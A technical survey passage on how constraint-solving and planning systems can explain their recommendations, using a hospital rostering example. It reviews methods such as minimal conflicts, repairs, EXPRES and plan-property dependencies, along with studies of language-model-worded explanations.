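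In the study, the explanations also depend on which constraints the program is allowed to remove. The researchers divided the constraints into a foreground, which could appear in an explanation, and a background, which always held. For conflicts, the foreground included the rule that no team can do two tasks at once, since a planner needs to see where tasks overlap. For repairs, they moved this rule to the background, since nobody can remove it. The nurse system could treat k1 and k3 the same way. They belong in the explanation of why Cem can't work, but a list of possible repairs should omit them, leaving only {k2}.

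The size of the smallest repair depends on which changes the model allows. With start times fixed, the program had to drop 6.29 tasks on average. When the researchers also let it move tasks to other times and gave it up to 25 seconds, it dropped only about one, but it changed more of the schedule. In the version that gave priority to keeping tasks with their original teams, about eight tasks still changed teams and 23 changed times.

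Bleukx and colleagues explain why a disrupted schedule fails, not why a planner's own alternative would. The calculation is much the same, because a disruption such as "team C is away until ten" enters the model as an extra condition, just as "not Ben" does. Answering a planner's question should therefore take a similar time in a model of this kind. The run times for conflicts and minimal repairs apply only to the version in which every task has a fixed start. Bleukx and colleagues leave explanations for the full scheduling problem to future work and had not yet tested with planners whether the explanations helped.

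### Recording reasons during the search

A system that has already stored its reasons can answer at once. This may matter on a ship under attack, though a delay of a second or two is acceptable in most offices. Truth maintenance systems, which AI researchers developed from the late 1970s, used this idea before the naval module did. They store each conclusion with the assumptions behind it, so if someone withdraws an assumption, the program can find the conclusions that depended on it. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version keeps every minimal set of assumptions that supports a conclusion. This makes alternatives easy to compare, but the record can grow exponentially.

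Jussien and Ouis (2001), in *User-friendly explanations for constraint programming*, describe how to limit the size of such a record. Their solver, PaLM, starts with a list of possible values for each choice and crosses off those that the constraints exclude. For each value it crosses off, it stores the constraints responsible and any of its own earlier choices that contributed. If it crosses off every value for a choice, the stored reasons together form a conflict. For Friday night, the solver would cross off Ben because of f, Cem because of k1 and Ana because of k2, giving the conflict {f, k1, k2} without further work.

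Storing every reason for every value would take exponential memory, so PaLM keeps one reason per value and deletes those that depend on choices it has since reversed. This makes the record less useful for answering questions about alternatives. Once k1 has excluded Cem, the solver does not exclude him again, so it never records k3. The head nurse would learn about the certificate but not about the day shift. The solver would also delete reasons that depended on a choice it later reversed, even if the head nurse's preferred roster included that choice.

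Another problem is that a stored reason may depend on the solver's own choices. Suppose Cem had no fixed day shift and the solver gave him Friday's while building the roster. It would then record that k3 excludes him from Friday night. That is true of that roster, but the head nurse could fairly reply that the solver should give the day shift to someone else. The system therefore has to check whether a stored reason depends on such a choice before presenting it as a constraint that blocks her alternative.

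The stored conflict may also contain unnecessary constraints. Jussien and Ouis give the example of three colleagues, Michael, Peter and Alan, who have four half-days to present their work to one another. Michael wants to speak last, to avoid the fourth half-day and to address the other two separately. No timetable satisfies all 14 constraints, and PaLM returns a conflict with nine of them. One of the nine, which bars Alan from presenting in the fourth half-day, is superfluous because Alan must present before Michael, and Michael can't present in the fourth half-day either. The other eight already conflict, so a pass of the deletion algorithm would remove the superfluous one.

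Timetabling research has produced a kind of record that takes less computation. Tomáš Müller's solver for university courses counts how often placing one class forced it to move another. The counts help the solver avoid repeating its mistakes, and they can show a timetabler which classes are hard to fit together. A high count shows only that two classes often conflicted during that particular search, and doesn't prove that they can't both keep their times.

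These records don't help if the search never reached the user's alternative. A solver that tries Ben first and finds that he meets every constraint may stop there and store nothing about Ana or Cem. The naval module can avoid this when there are only two orders to compare, because it can test both. At the aircraft site, there are roughly 10⁶⁴ ways to assign 67 tasks to nine teams, ignoring constraints. A solver can exclude huge numbers of these without checking each one, and it may exclude some only because they score worse than a plan it already has.

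### Preparing answers before anyone asks

A system can also search for conflicts in advance, separately from the search for a recommendation. Le and colleagues (2024) tested this on product configurators, programs that check whether a customer's chosen options fit together. They stored 136 minimal conflicts for a 6,467-feature model of the Linux operating system. Their program looks for a stored conflict that matches the customer's request and runs QuickXplain only if it finds none or if a preferable conflict exists.

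When the right conflict was in the store, the average time fell by a little under half, from 3.58 to 1.97 seconds for conflicts with two constraints and from 15.92 to 9.07 seconds for those with eight. The lookup took only 3 to 5 milliseconds. Most of the remaining time was probably spent checking that the store wasn't missing a conflict the customer would prefer. When nothing in the store matched, the program was slightly slower than QuickXplain alone, taking 18.91 seconds for the larger conflicts.

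Filling the store isn't easy either. In *Robust Lazy Conflict Detection via Multi-Conflict Extraction and Genetic Diversity Control*, Le, Feldgrill and Felfernig (2026) generate artificial customer requests, store the conflicts they find and combine the requests into new ones. They report that the earlier version of this method typically found only 20–30% of the minimal conflicts. Their improved version, which extracts up to ten conflicts from each request and can restart when it stops finding new ones, finds up to 85%. But on the largest of their five models, which has 2,670 constraints, the best variant found about 2,097 conflicts on average, less than a quarter of the total of at least 8,981.

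These percentages count every conflict equally, but a system only needs the conflicts its users will ask about. On a ward where the head nurse always objects to the same few assignments, a store with a quarter of all conflicts might cover nearly every question or miss most of them. Randomly generated requests can't show which is more likely.

Changes in the facts are a greater problem for a ward than for a product catalogue. If Ana agrees to move her leave, both stored conflicts for "not Ben" are out of date, because both relied on k2. The system can find them easily if each entry lists its constraints and the facts behind them. Adding a constraint does not invalidate a stored conflict, since a set of constraints that no plan can satisfy remains unsatisfiable, but it can invalidate a stored repair. If the hospital introduces a limit on consecutive nights and Ana has already reached it, moving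 her leave no longer makes her available, and a system that relied on the old repair would send the head nurse to negotiate with Ana for nothing.

For a roster, it therefore makes sense to compute the reasons when the head nurse asks, using the facts at that moment. Preparing them in advance makes more sense for a naval system, provided it can guess the operator's alternative. As soon as it has displayed its recommendation, the system could take whatever constraints the search recorded, trim them with the deletion algorithm, and check the facts again before showing the result.

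## What can the system say when the user's plan is allowed but worse?

Suppose Ana agrees to move her leave, so that choosing her would break none of the four constraints. The system still recommends Ben, because Friday night would take Ana past her contracted hours (though not past the weekly cap) and the ward would have to pay 150 in overtime. The 2006 naval module would have no stored reason to offer. This is a serious gap in rostering, where many requirements are only preferences, so many of a head nurse's alternatives would be feasible but score worse.

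### Treating the score as a constraint

The standard device is to turn the objective function into one more constraint. Once the solver has found its recommendation, x*, the system adds the condition

f₀(x) ≤ f₀(x*)

where f₀ is the cost of a plan. Any plan that meets this bound is at least as good as the recommendation. A feasible but worse plan breaks it, so the system can look for minimal conflicts and repairs with the same algorithms as before.

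Suppose Ben has formally asked for Friday night off, and the ward's objective adds a charge of 40 for every such request it turns down:

| Cost term | Ben works | Ana works |
|---|---|---|
| Overtime | 0 | 150 |
| Request for the night off turned down | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 150 |

The bound (k5) limits the total to 40, so "Ana instead" breaks it. If Cem would cost nothing extra, "not Ben" has two minimal repairs, {k5} and {k1, k3}. Nobody can lift k1 or k3, so the head nurse can give Ben the night off only by lifting k5 and accepting a more expensive roster.

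Because the bound allows ties, Ana would meet it if she also cost 40, and the system should then report that the two choices are equally good. If the bound required a strictly better plan, it would exclude her, and the system would present a tie as a fault in the head nurse's plan. The test can also expose a poor recommendation. If the solver stopped before proving that its plan was the best, it may now find a cheaper one that meets the user's wish, as sometimes happened in Krarup and colleagues' experiments.

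"Ana instead would break k5" is nearly useless as an explanation, though. Every feasible plan that scores worse breaks k5, so the head nurse would get the same answer for any such plan and learn only that the system prefers Ben. Giving her the totals, 150 and 40, is not much better. She needs the separate terms. Choosing Ana adds 150 for overtime and removes the penalty of 40 for denying Ben's request, so her plan scores 110 worse. From this she can see that the system did consider Ben's request, and how much worse the plan would score if it were granted.

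### Finding a plan to compare

"Ana instead" has a definite cost only if the rest of the roster is settled. Otherwise the system needs a complete plan that includes Ana before it can itemise the difference. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, get one by adding the user's wish as a constraint and solving the problem again. Their solver maximises

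α × (quality of the new plan) − β × (number of changes from the recommendation)

so that the new plan doesn't differ from the old one more than it has to. In their example, several people share a storage depot, and Alice asks why her bed isn't in it. The solver puts her bed in and takes Bob's out. Alice's bed is worth 2 to her and Bob's is worth 4 to him, so a short explanation reports a loss of 2, while a full one lists both beds and their values.

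The weights α and β affect which plan the system compares with the recommendation. If α is much larger, the system uses the best plan that grants the user's wish, though it may differ from the recommendation in many places. If β is much larger, the list of differences is shorter, but the plan may be worse than it needs to be, which exaggerates the loss of quality from granting the wish. Zehtabi and colleagues ran both versions on 100 problems of each of four types. The two versions gave the same quality and the same number of changes in 67 of the storage problems, but in only 9 of the vehicle-routing problems. A head nurse deciding whether to give Ben the night off should probably get the version that favours quality, since it shows the smallest loss of quality that granting his wish requires.

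### EXPRES: which wishes took this one's place?

Some organisations rank types of preference instead of adding up costs. The scheduler meets as many preferences of the most important type as it can before it considers the next type, so there is no sum to itemise. *Explaining Preference-Driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this case called EXPRES, which explains an unmet preference by pointing to the satisfied preferences that took its place.

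They developed it at the bank J.P. Morgan, which had to share out a limited number of desks when staff returned to the office during the pandemic. The bank ranked four types of preference:

1. having a desk for a minimum number of days in the week
2. having a desk on the day of an important meeting
3. being in on the same day as a colleague from one's working group
4. having a desk on a favourite weekday

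In the paper's example, Edith wants to come in on Thursdays, a preference of the fourth type, but five colleagues have the five desks that day.

A reason in EXPRES is a triple ⟨p, a, u⟩, where p is a satisfied preference, a is an assignment in the schedule (such as Bob having a desk on Thursday) and u is the unmet preference. It means that u lost out over assignment a because the schedule satisfied p. A reason is well defined if it meets three conditions:

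- p affects a. Bob's Thursday meeting affects his Thursday desk, for example.
- a is one of the assignments that kept u from being met. For Edith, these are the five Thursday desks, so Daphne's desk on Monday can't serve as a reason.
- p is of a type at least as important as u's.

An explanation is *sound* if all its reasons are well defined, and *complete* if it gives a reason for every assignment that stood in the way. It is *optimal* if it cites the most important preferences available, so that their ranks have the smallest possible sum.

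To choose the reasons, the system solves a second, smaller optimisation problem. Let x(p, a) be 1 if the explanation uses p to justify assignment a, and 0 if it doesn't, and let O(p) be the rank of p's type, with 1 the most important. The system minimises

Σ x(p, a) × O(p)

subject to three requirements. Each assignment that stood in the way gets exactly one reason, x(p, a) can be 1 only if p affects a, and it can be 1 only if O(p) ≤ O(u). The first requirement makes the explanation complete, and the other two make it sound.

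The best explanation for Edith is that George, Bob and Charlie need their desks to reach their minimum number of days, Alice has a meeting, and Fei has a colleague from her working group to see. The ranks of these reasons add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 8. An explanation that cited Alice's working group instead of her meeting would still be sound and complete, but its total would be 9, so it would not be optimal. Since no requirement links one desk to another, the solver only has to pick the most important applicable preference for each desk. With 50 employees, it found the best explanation in under half a second on average.

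The system may explain an unmet preference by citing another of the same rank. If one of the five colleagues had a desk only because he also likes Thursdays, his wish would count the same as Edith's. Pozanco and colleagues take this to suggest that another optimal schedule would have met her wish. If so, an honest explanation is that somebody had to miss out and the solver happened to choose her, which gives her good grounds to ask for next Thursday.

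But the inference isn't certain. Edith accepts at most two days a week, so giving her a desk on Thursday might mean she can't have one on the day she has a meeting. The system can check by requiring that Edith come in on Thursday and that the schedule be at least as good as the present one, then solving again. If it finds a schedule, that schedule ties with the present one.

A higher-ranked reason also doesn't prove that Edith's wish was impossible to grant. Giving her Fei's desk would lose one working-group preference, but if Edith and George had also asked to be in together on Thursday, it would gain another, and the number met would stay the same. EXPRES checks what each occupant of a desk would lose, but not whether a different schedule could make up for the loss. Here too, solving again would show whether one could.

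Sometimes the method finds no explanation. In simulations with ten employees, this happened in about 35% of the problems in which someone didn't get their minimum number of days. An unmet minimum can be justified only by another minimum that was met, and in the most crowded schedules too few were met. A better explanation in those cases would be the constraint itself, that there weren't enough desks.

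EXPRES also needs a complete ranking of the preference types, and someone has to write the rules for which preferences affect which assignments. EXPRES doesn't fit the ward's objective, in which enough turned-down requests could outweigh an overtime payment.

### Plan-property dependencies: what would have to go?

Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) point out in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* that when the system compares its plan with only one alternative, the two may differ in ways unrelated to the user's question. If the new roster with Ana also changes who works on Sunday, the head nurse can't tell whether her request required that change or the solver just happened to make it. The paper's method looks for properties shared by *every* plan that grants the request.

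They start with a set of plan properties, which are statements that are either true or false of a plan, such as "Ben has Friday night off" or "the ward pays no overtime". One property entails another if every possible plan with the first also has the second. The useful entailments for explanation are exclusions, which have the form

A ⇒ not all of B

where A and B are sets of goals. Any plan that achieves everything in A has to give up at least one goal in B. On the ward, every feasible roster that gives Ben the night off uses Ana, so it includes overtime. The answer to "why not give Ben the night off?" is therefore "because then you would have to pay overtime", however the solver arranges the other shifts.

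An exclusion holds exactly when no plan can achieve all the goals in A and B together. To find the strongest exclusions, the system looks for minimal conflicts between goals, with the rules of the problem always in force. Eifler and colleagues describe two ways to find them all:

- Start with the full set of goals and ask a planning program whether any plan achieves it. If none does, try each set with one goal fewer, and continue down from every set that is still impossible. An impossible set is a minimal conflict if all the sets just below it are possible.
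- Start with no goals and add them one at a time, continuing up from every set that is still possible until the planner reaches impossible ones.

In the paper's example, a truck with 13 units of fuel can deliver any two of three packages but not all three. Working down from the full set, the planner finds that delivering all three is impossible and delivering each pair is possible, so the full set is the only minimal conflict. If the user asks why the truck doesn't deliver the first package, the system can answer that delivering it would mean leaving out the second or the third. With 16 units of fuel, the truck could deliver all three.

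The goals can also concern how a plan works. In another version of the truck problem, a user asks why the plan doesn't avoid a busy road. One answer is that if it did, a single truck could no longer deliver all the packages.

Finding every conflict takes a lot of computation for goals too. Answering one question takes less, because the system treats the goals in the question as compulsory and looks for conflicts only among the rest. Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues' *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* presents two faster algorithms that avoid solving nearly the same planning problem again for every set of goals. One builds a compact record of all the situations a plan can reach within its cost limit, then checks each set of goals against the record. The other searches those situations once, keeping track of the largest sets of goals achieved so far and skipping any branch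 that can't improve on them. With the loosest of three cost limits, the second algorithm found all the conflicts in 745 of 1,517 test problems, compared with 522 for the original method.

A system can do this work before the user sees a plan, so that it has an answer ready for any question about the listed goals. The tool that Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested with users in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* gives one of three answers. If granting a wish would mean giving up something the current plan achieves, the tool lists what would have to go. If the goals the user has insisted on can't all be met, it lists the conflicts among them. If the wish is compatible with those goals, it replies, "Actually yes, we can", which a system that only defended its recommendation could not do.

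The method doesn't explain why goals conflict. For example, "You would have to pay overtime" leaves out the certificate and the day shift that rule out Cem. A head nurse who asks about those also needs to see the stored constraints.

### "Who decided that overtime matters more?"

The head nurse may accept every figure in the cost table and still object to the 40, because somebody chose it and a different number could reverse the recommendation. She would be right to object if the system had presented Ben as simply the best choice, since he is best only under the ward's weights.

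The system can say who set the penalty for turning down Ben's request and how much it affects the recommendation. Ana becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds 150, nearly four times its present value. If the penalty were 140, the recommendation would depend on a small difference that perhaps nobody had considered. This threshold compares only two plans, and in a full roster a third might become better than both as the penalty changes, so the system should solve the problem again with the new penalty before telling the user what would happen.

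A strict ranking is harder to adjust. Under the bank's rules, no number of favourite weekdays can outweigh one person's minimum number of days. Pozanco and colleagues suggest offering other sound explanations to employees who would rank the preferences differently. Edith, for instance, might find an explanation based on working groups more convincing than one based on meetings. But she still wouldn't get her desk, and she might get the wrong idea of what the company values most. If she disputes the company's ranking, it would be more honest to show her the schedule her own ranking would produce and tell her who can change the company's.

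Plan-property dependencies avoid part of the problem because they use no weights. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues argue that fixed weights make little sense when people with conflicting interests still have to work out which trade-off they want. Someone may care less about a goal after learning how many others it rules out. Giving Ben the night off means paying overtime, however much anyone values the night off or the money. But someone still has to choose which goals to list and how much a plan may cost. If nobody listed "Ana keeps her leave" as a goal, the system won't show that giving Ben the night off requires Ana to give up her leave.

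## Which constraints should the system present first, and in what words?

A system that can compute conflicts, repairs and costs soon has more reasons than a user wants to read. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to plan a family's afternoon, a task in which 19 goals produced 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal repairs. Irandoust and Benaskeur's rule would shorten such a list. If the alternative breaks a non-relaxable constraint, the system presents that constraint and leaves out the relaxable ones. The rule works when the user names a replacement ("Cem instead"), but not when the user only rejects the recommendation ("not Ben").

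### When does one broken constraint settle the matter?

On the original Friday, with Ana on leave, "Cem instead" breaks k1 because Cem has no intensive-care certificate. Moving Ana's leave or paying overtime wouldn't change that, so the system can give this reason alone.

"Not Ben" has the minimal conflict {f, k2, k3}, which includes the non-relaxable k3. Under the 2006 rule, the system would report that Cem can't work a night after a day shift and would omit Ana's leave, the only fact the head nurse can do anything about. The head nurse would conclude that Ben has to work, although he would be free if Ana moved her leave.

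The mistake is to treat k3 as an obstacle to the whole alternative when it excludes only Cem. The matter is settled only if the alternative conflicts with the non-relaxable constraints alone. To find out, the system sets aside every relaxable constraint and asks the solver whether any plan still grants the user's wish, which takes one call:

| Alternative | Who is left under k1, k3 and k4 alone? | Is the matter settled? |
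|---|---|---|
| Cem instead | Nobody | Yes |
| Ana instead | Ana | No, she could move her leave |
| Not Ben | Ana | No, for the same reason |

The naval paper's example of a sufficient reason passes this test. If the rules on the use of force forbid acting on a threat, they exclude every plan that includes that action.

Fouilhé and colleagues built an equivalent test into their system, which treats the facts of the task as fixed but lets the user give up goals. To answer "why not?", the system takes the minimal conflicts between the user's wish and the goals that the current plan achieves, then removes the wish from each. If one is then empty, the wish conflicts with the fixed facts alone, and the system replies that the wish is impossible. To answer "how?", it looks for minimal repairs that keep the wish, and gives the same reply if there are none.

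The system may still have to choose which of several non-relaxable constraints to present first. For Cem, it should start with k1 rather than k3, because the head nurse could rearrange his day shift but can't get him a certificate by Friday.

### How many reasons, and in what order?

The 2006 module limits the number of constraints it presents at once. For a partial alternative, such a limit can leave out part of a conflict. "Ana is on leave" doesn't explain why Ben has to work unless the head nurse also knows why Cem can't. The system should therefore limit the number of conflicts instead, and present each one in full. One conflict is often enough for a first answer, such as "Cem has no intensive-care certificate, so only Ana could replace Ben, and she is on leave."

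The first answer should make sense by itself, because many users won't ask for another. In the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, half of the conversations with the language-model version ended after one question and one answer. The average was 4.3 turns, though, so it was worth having further reasons ready for users who continued. The part of the system that words the answers receives the repairs along with the conflicts, in case a user asks "why?" and then "how?".

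On a ward, the system can rarely guess the user's alternative, so it would usually do better to wait for a question. An exception is a recorded request that it has turned down. If Ben formally asked for Friday off, the roster could include a note that granting his request would require Ana to move her leave.

Irandoust and Benaskeur propose ranking reasons by likely objection, which requires the system to predict objections. Designers could ask future users, as Fouilhé and colleagues did at a manufacturing company to collect their six types of question. They could also keep a log of past questions, though a log can be misleading if the system influenced what people asked. The language-model version in the study suggested up to three questions for each plan, and 61.7% of the questions its users asked came from these suggestions. They mostly asked whether they could add another goal, probably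 because the system often suggested that question. Suggesting questions is still a reasonable substitute for prediction, since the user picks the objection. It also helps people who don't know what to ask, a common problem in the pilot study.

If the system ranks constraints by the user's likely objections, it may not start with the one the user most needs to hear about. The head nurse in the example already had Ana's leave in mind but had overlooked the certificate and the rule about day shifts. This ranking would put the leave first, but she needs to hear about the certificate to understand the recommendation.

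Lera-Leri and colleagues recommend showing the shortest conflict because they consider concise explanations easier to understand. But both conflicts for "not Ben" are the same length, and in other cases a longer conflict of familiar rules may be easier to follow than a short one that relies on an obscure contract clause. A designer who prefers familiar rules can have the deletion algorithm test them last, which makes them more likely to stay in the conflict. Neither research group tested which kind of conflict users understand better.

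### From solver constraints to the user's terms

A rule that a nurse can state in one sentence may be thousands of constraints in the solver. In a roster for 120 nurses over eight weeks, k3 alone becomes more than 6,000 constraints, one for each nurse and day. Jussien and Ouis handle this by arranging the constraints in a tree. The developer marks where each group of constraints begins and ends in the program and gives the group a short description. Each user has a "cut" through the tree, the set of groups that the user understands. The system replaces each constraint in a conflict with the group in the user's cut that contains it.

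In their example of three colleagues who can't fit their presentations into four half-days, the same conflict gives three explanations:

- The room manager learns only that the conference problem has no solution.
- John, who organises the meeting, learns that Michael's wishes clash with the rule that nobody can attend two presentations at once.
- Michael sees his three wishes listed separately, with everything else lumped together as "the conference problem".

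The method requires each constraint to belong to a single group. Jussien and Ouis could arrange every problem they considered this way, but the best arrangement may depend on the question. "Cem can't work Friday night after Friday's day shift" could go under Cem's availability or under the rules on rest. A head nurse who asks about Cem would want to see it with his other constraints, while someone auditing the roster would want it with the other rest rules.

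Grouping can also make a minimal conflict misleading. In the paper's sample session, the system lists four groups: the implicit rules of the timetable and Michael's three wishes. Michael gives up his wish to hear Peter and Alan before he speaks, but the other three groups still conflict. He then agrees to come on the fourth half-day, and the solver finds a timetable. When he asks for his first wish back, the solver can grant that too, so he hadn't needed to give it up.

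Trimming the solver's conflict wouldn't have prevented this. The eight constraints that remain after trimming are all necessary, and they still come from all four groups. But they don't include the rule that nobody can speak and listen in the same half-day, which is one of the implicit rules. Once the system includes that whole group, it no longer needs Michael's wish about the order to explain the conflict. If he insists on addressing Peter and Alan separately, the four presentations need four half-days, but he is willing to attend only three. The system should therefore run the deletion algorithm again on groups instead of single constraints. Michael would then see only the two wishes that matter, and he could solve the problem by giving up either.

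### Grouping reasons and leaving out names

Explanations of staff schedules include information about other staff. EXPRES, which allocates desks at J.P. Morgan, first uses a sentence template to give one reason per desk: a colleague got it because their type of preference is more important than the one the system couldn't meet. Pozanco and colleagues then group the reasons by day and type of preference, so Edith's five reasons become three, about minimum days, a meeting and a working group. Where privacy matters, they recommend removing the names.

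That may not hide much in a small office, where Edith can see who is at the desks on Thursday and may guess who had the meeting. If Alice's meeting is confidential, the system can cite her working group instead. The system usually has many explanations to choose from. In simulations with ten employees, an unmet preference had an average of 19.7 sound and complete explanations.

How much to reveal also depends on who is asking. The head nurse needs Ana's name so that she can talk to Ana about moving her leave. If Ben asks why he is working, it may be enough to tell him that no other qualified nurse is available. Jussien and Ouis designed their cuts to make explanations understandable, but the cuts could also limit what each person sees. Ben's version could hide Ana's leave inside a broader group.

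Templates need as much care as the reasons they present. EXPRES can explain an unmet preference by citing another of the same rank, but its general template describes the other preference as "more important", which would be false in that case. A second template for ties would fix this.

Pozanco and colleagues also asked 28 employees to choose the three most satisfying of six explanations in each of two scenarios. The most popular explanation, chosen by 22 and 23 people, cited the highest-ranked preferences. But 17 and 14 people chose the vaguest of the explanations that colleagues had written, which in Edith's case said little more than that too many people wanted to come in on Thursday. The participants saw only one employee's preferences and schedule, so they couldn't check any of the explanations. Their choices show which ones sounded satisfying, which a vague explanation can do without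 giving the real reasons.

### Templates or a language model?

With templates, a designer writes one sentence for each type of constraint, such as "Subject u is compulsory", and the system fills in the details. The result is predictable but can read like a list. A language model can turn the same reasons into connected prose and answer follow-up questions, but it may change or omit some reasons.

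A language model may also make up reasons if it has no solver to rely on. Lera-Leri and colleagues gave a language model a degree plan and asked why a programming course was not in semester 3. Moving the course there would have produced an equally good plan, and their solver correctly found no conflict. The question implied that there was a reason, and the model generated the false reason that the move would violate the timing of prerequisites for courses scheduled earlier in the plan.

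*TRACE-CS* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) compared explanations produced with and without a solver on 550 questions about course schedules. The system uses a solver to compute a minimal set of reasons, looks up a short English label for each, and has a language model, GPT-4.1, combine the labels into an answer. The researchers judged all of the system's explanations correct, compared with 54.1% when GPT-4.1 had the schedule and the rules but no solver. They checked their own system's explanations by hand, so the perfect score deserves some caution. GPT-4.1 alone also wrote nearly twice as much, because it tended to list most of the rules that applied even though it was told to include only the relevant ones. It was faster than the full system, taking 4.3 seconds compared with 14.7.

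An explanation can be correct and still leave out reasons. Lera-Leri and colleagues measured how many of the solver's reasons GPT-4o mentioned when answering 130 questions about degree plans and construction-style project schedules. Given the reasons as a plain list, GPT-4o mentioned 64% of them for degree plans and 69% for projects. For one question with eight reasons, it gave three and added that university rules "may restrict" when students can take certain subjects.

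The researchers improved this by also telling the model which constraints share choices. In a minimal conflict, these links always connect all the constraints. If the constraints fell into two groups with no choice in common, each group would have a plan that satisfied it, and combining the two plans would satisfy every constraint, so there would be no conflict. The model can therefore follow the links from the user's question to every reason. With the links, it mentioned 84% of the reasons for degree plans and 85% for projects, including all eight in the example. The links made little difference when there were fewer than five reasons, because the model could give a complete answer from the list alone.

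Even a score of 84% is a problem for this kind of explanation, because every constraint in a minimal conflict is necessary. An answer that omits one no longer shows that the alternative is impossible. A system can reasonably leave out something the head nurse already knows, but the language model's omissions don't depend on what she knows. The scores also reflect only missing reasons, not false statements. The explanations of degree plans were also hard to read, with or without the links. Readers would need about 21 years of education to understand them, according to a standard formula.

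A language model can make false statements even when it is given a correct proof. *Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (Pacheco, Somenzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to explain a solver's proofs for a puzzle in which players shade squares on a grid and no two shaded squares may share an edge. In one sample proof, shading a certain square would force two neighbouring squares to be shaded too. The model wrote that one of the two must stay unshaded and, in the next sentence, that both are shaded. Its conclusion is right, but a reader trying to follow the argument would get stuck.

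Fouilhé and colleagues compared templates with a language model, using the same computed conflicts. The 66 people with the language model scored 20.8 on average and the 65 with templates scored 20.5, out of a possible 27, which is not a significant difference. Those with the language model rated the explanations as more helpful, but they could also type questions freely, pick from suggestions and ask about several goals at once, so the higher ratings may not be due to the wording. The researchers did not measure whether the model's summaries were accurate, but they checked 100 questions and found that it had interpreted 91 correctly. Most of the errors led it to ask for a needless clarification or to answer without consulting the planner when the question required it. Vasileiou and Yeoh guard against misreadings by asking users to confirm the system's interpretation before it computes an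 answer.

Speed is a good reason to automate the wording, but it doesn't favour a language model over templates. In *OptiChat* (2025), experts took 23 to 55 minutes to describe an optimisation model and diagnose why it had no solution, even with a tool that isolated the conflicting constraints. A language model with the same kind of tool took less than a minute. Templates are at least as fast once someone has written them. People aren't necessarily more accurate either. Ten managers and assistants who knew the J.P. Morgan scheduling tool took about three minutes to explain each unmet preference, and Pozanco and colleagues judged none of their explanations to be complete or sound.

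These tests used language models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may omit less. For now, a designer can use both methods. Both course-planning systems already store a sentence for each constraint, so they could list those sentences below the model's summary. A head nurse who doubted the summary could then check it against the list.

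## How should the system respond to each kind of objection?

A head nurse may still disagree after reading why Ben has to work on Friday, and the system's response should depend on what she disputes. If she asks it to waive the rest rule for Cem, the system has to work out what would happen without that rule. If she says that Cem got his certificate last week, the staff records may be out of date, and repeating that he has no certificate won't help. Irandoust and Benaskeur anticipate only requests to change a relaxable constraint, but users can object in at least four other ways.

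### Five objections and what each one changes

| Objection | Example | What the system does | Effect on the feasible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift that constraint | "Waive the rest rule for Cem" | Removes the constraint and solves again | Can only add plans |
| The fact behind it is wrong | "Cem passed his certificate last week" | Corrects the data and solves again | Can add or remove plans |
| You don't know about this | "Ben is ill" | Adds a constraint and solves again | Can only remove plans |
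| Your priorities are wrong | "Ben's request should count for more" | Changes the weights or the ranking and solves again | None, but a different plan may be best |
| Then what about this other plan? | "Ana instead" | Tests the new alternative | None |

How an objection changes the set of feasible plans determines how much earlier work the system can reuse. If the head nurse adds a constraint that the recommended roster already meets, the new constraint can only rule out other rosters. The recommended roster is still the best one, so the system doesn't need to solve the problem again. Lifting a constraint or correcting a fact can invalidate only the stored conflicts that relied on that constraint or fact, and new weights affect only the conflicts that involve the cost bound, k5.

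People don't always say which kind of objection they are making. "Ben can't do Friday" might mean that he is ill, which calls for a new constraint, or that he has had a terrible week, which is closer to a preference. If the system treats his bad week as a constraint while Ana is on leave, no feasible roster is left. If it treats his illness as a preference, it may put a sick nurse on the night shift. The system should ask the head nurse which she means before it solves again.

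### Following the head nurse's objections to the end

Suppose she asks for Cem and hears that he has no certificate (k1) and already has Friday's day shift (k3). She asks the system to waive the rest rule (k3). Nobody on the ward can waive it, but if the system just refuses, she might argue for an exception. The system can avoid that argument by removing k3 and solving again with Cem on the night shift. Constraint k1 still rules him out, so a waiver wouldn't help her even if someone granted it. The system can then offer the minimal repair, {k1, k3}, so that she doesn't have to try the constraints one at a time.

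The head nurse next asks for Ana, whose only obstacle is her leave (k2), and reports that Ana is willing to move it. The system removes the leave from Friday, solves again and finds a feasible roster. It has no other constraint to cite, so it has to accept that Ana can work. If her roster costs nothing extra, the system should recommend it, because it also meets the head nurse's wish to spare Ben. If it costs 150 in overtime, the system can still rate Ben's roster as better, but it has to tell the head nurse that Ana's roster is possible and scores 110 worse, and let her decide.

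A system designed to persuade could easily lack this step. Every prepared reply in the naval paper defends the recommendation, so none of them helps when the operator's objection is right.

The head nurse may then say that the ward's priorities are wrong and that the penalty for turning down a request should be 200 instead of 40. That would make Ana the better choice, but the penalty applies to every request in the roster, so other nurses' shifts might change. If the head nurse only wants Ben off this Friday, she can choose Ana's roster and leave the penalty at 40.

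### Adding the user's question to the problem

Krarup and colleagues handle new alternatives and missing constraints the same way. Their system turns the user's question into a constraint, adds it to the planning problem, solves the restricted problem, and compares the new plan with the original.

In the running example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets. The original plan has Jerry carry both and takes about 20 time units. A user might ask why Tom doesn't load the second pallet, since he passes the shelf where it stands. The system makes a copy of the loading action that also records that Tom has loaded this pallet, then adds that record to the goals. Any plan that reaches the goals must now have Tom load the pallet, and an unmodified planning program can search for one. The plan it finds takes 23.5 time units.

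The interface highlights the actions that differ and shows the cost of both plans, but the user has to work out why the new plan is slower. In this case, two robots can't be in the same place, so Jerry has to wait until Tom has left the shelf. A minimal conflict that included the cost bound could identify that rule.

The system's response should depend on how the two plans compare. If the new plan is worse, Krarup and colleagues recommend showing which differences make it worse. If it is better, the system should acknowledge this and show what improved. When the user has several competing aims, it may be that neither plan is better overall, and the system can then show the advantages of each. If the planner finds no plan, Krarup and colleagues' system only reports the failure.

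A planner's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that the user's wish is impossible. In tests with randomly generated questions, the planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 of 840 restricted problems, but none of the 86 was proved unsolvable. A system should therefore be able to answer "not settled" as well as "possible" and "impossible", and should call a wish impossible only when the solver has proved it.

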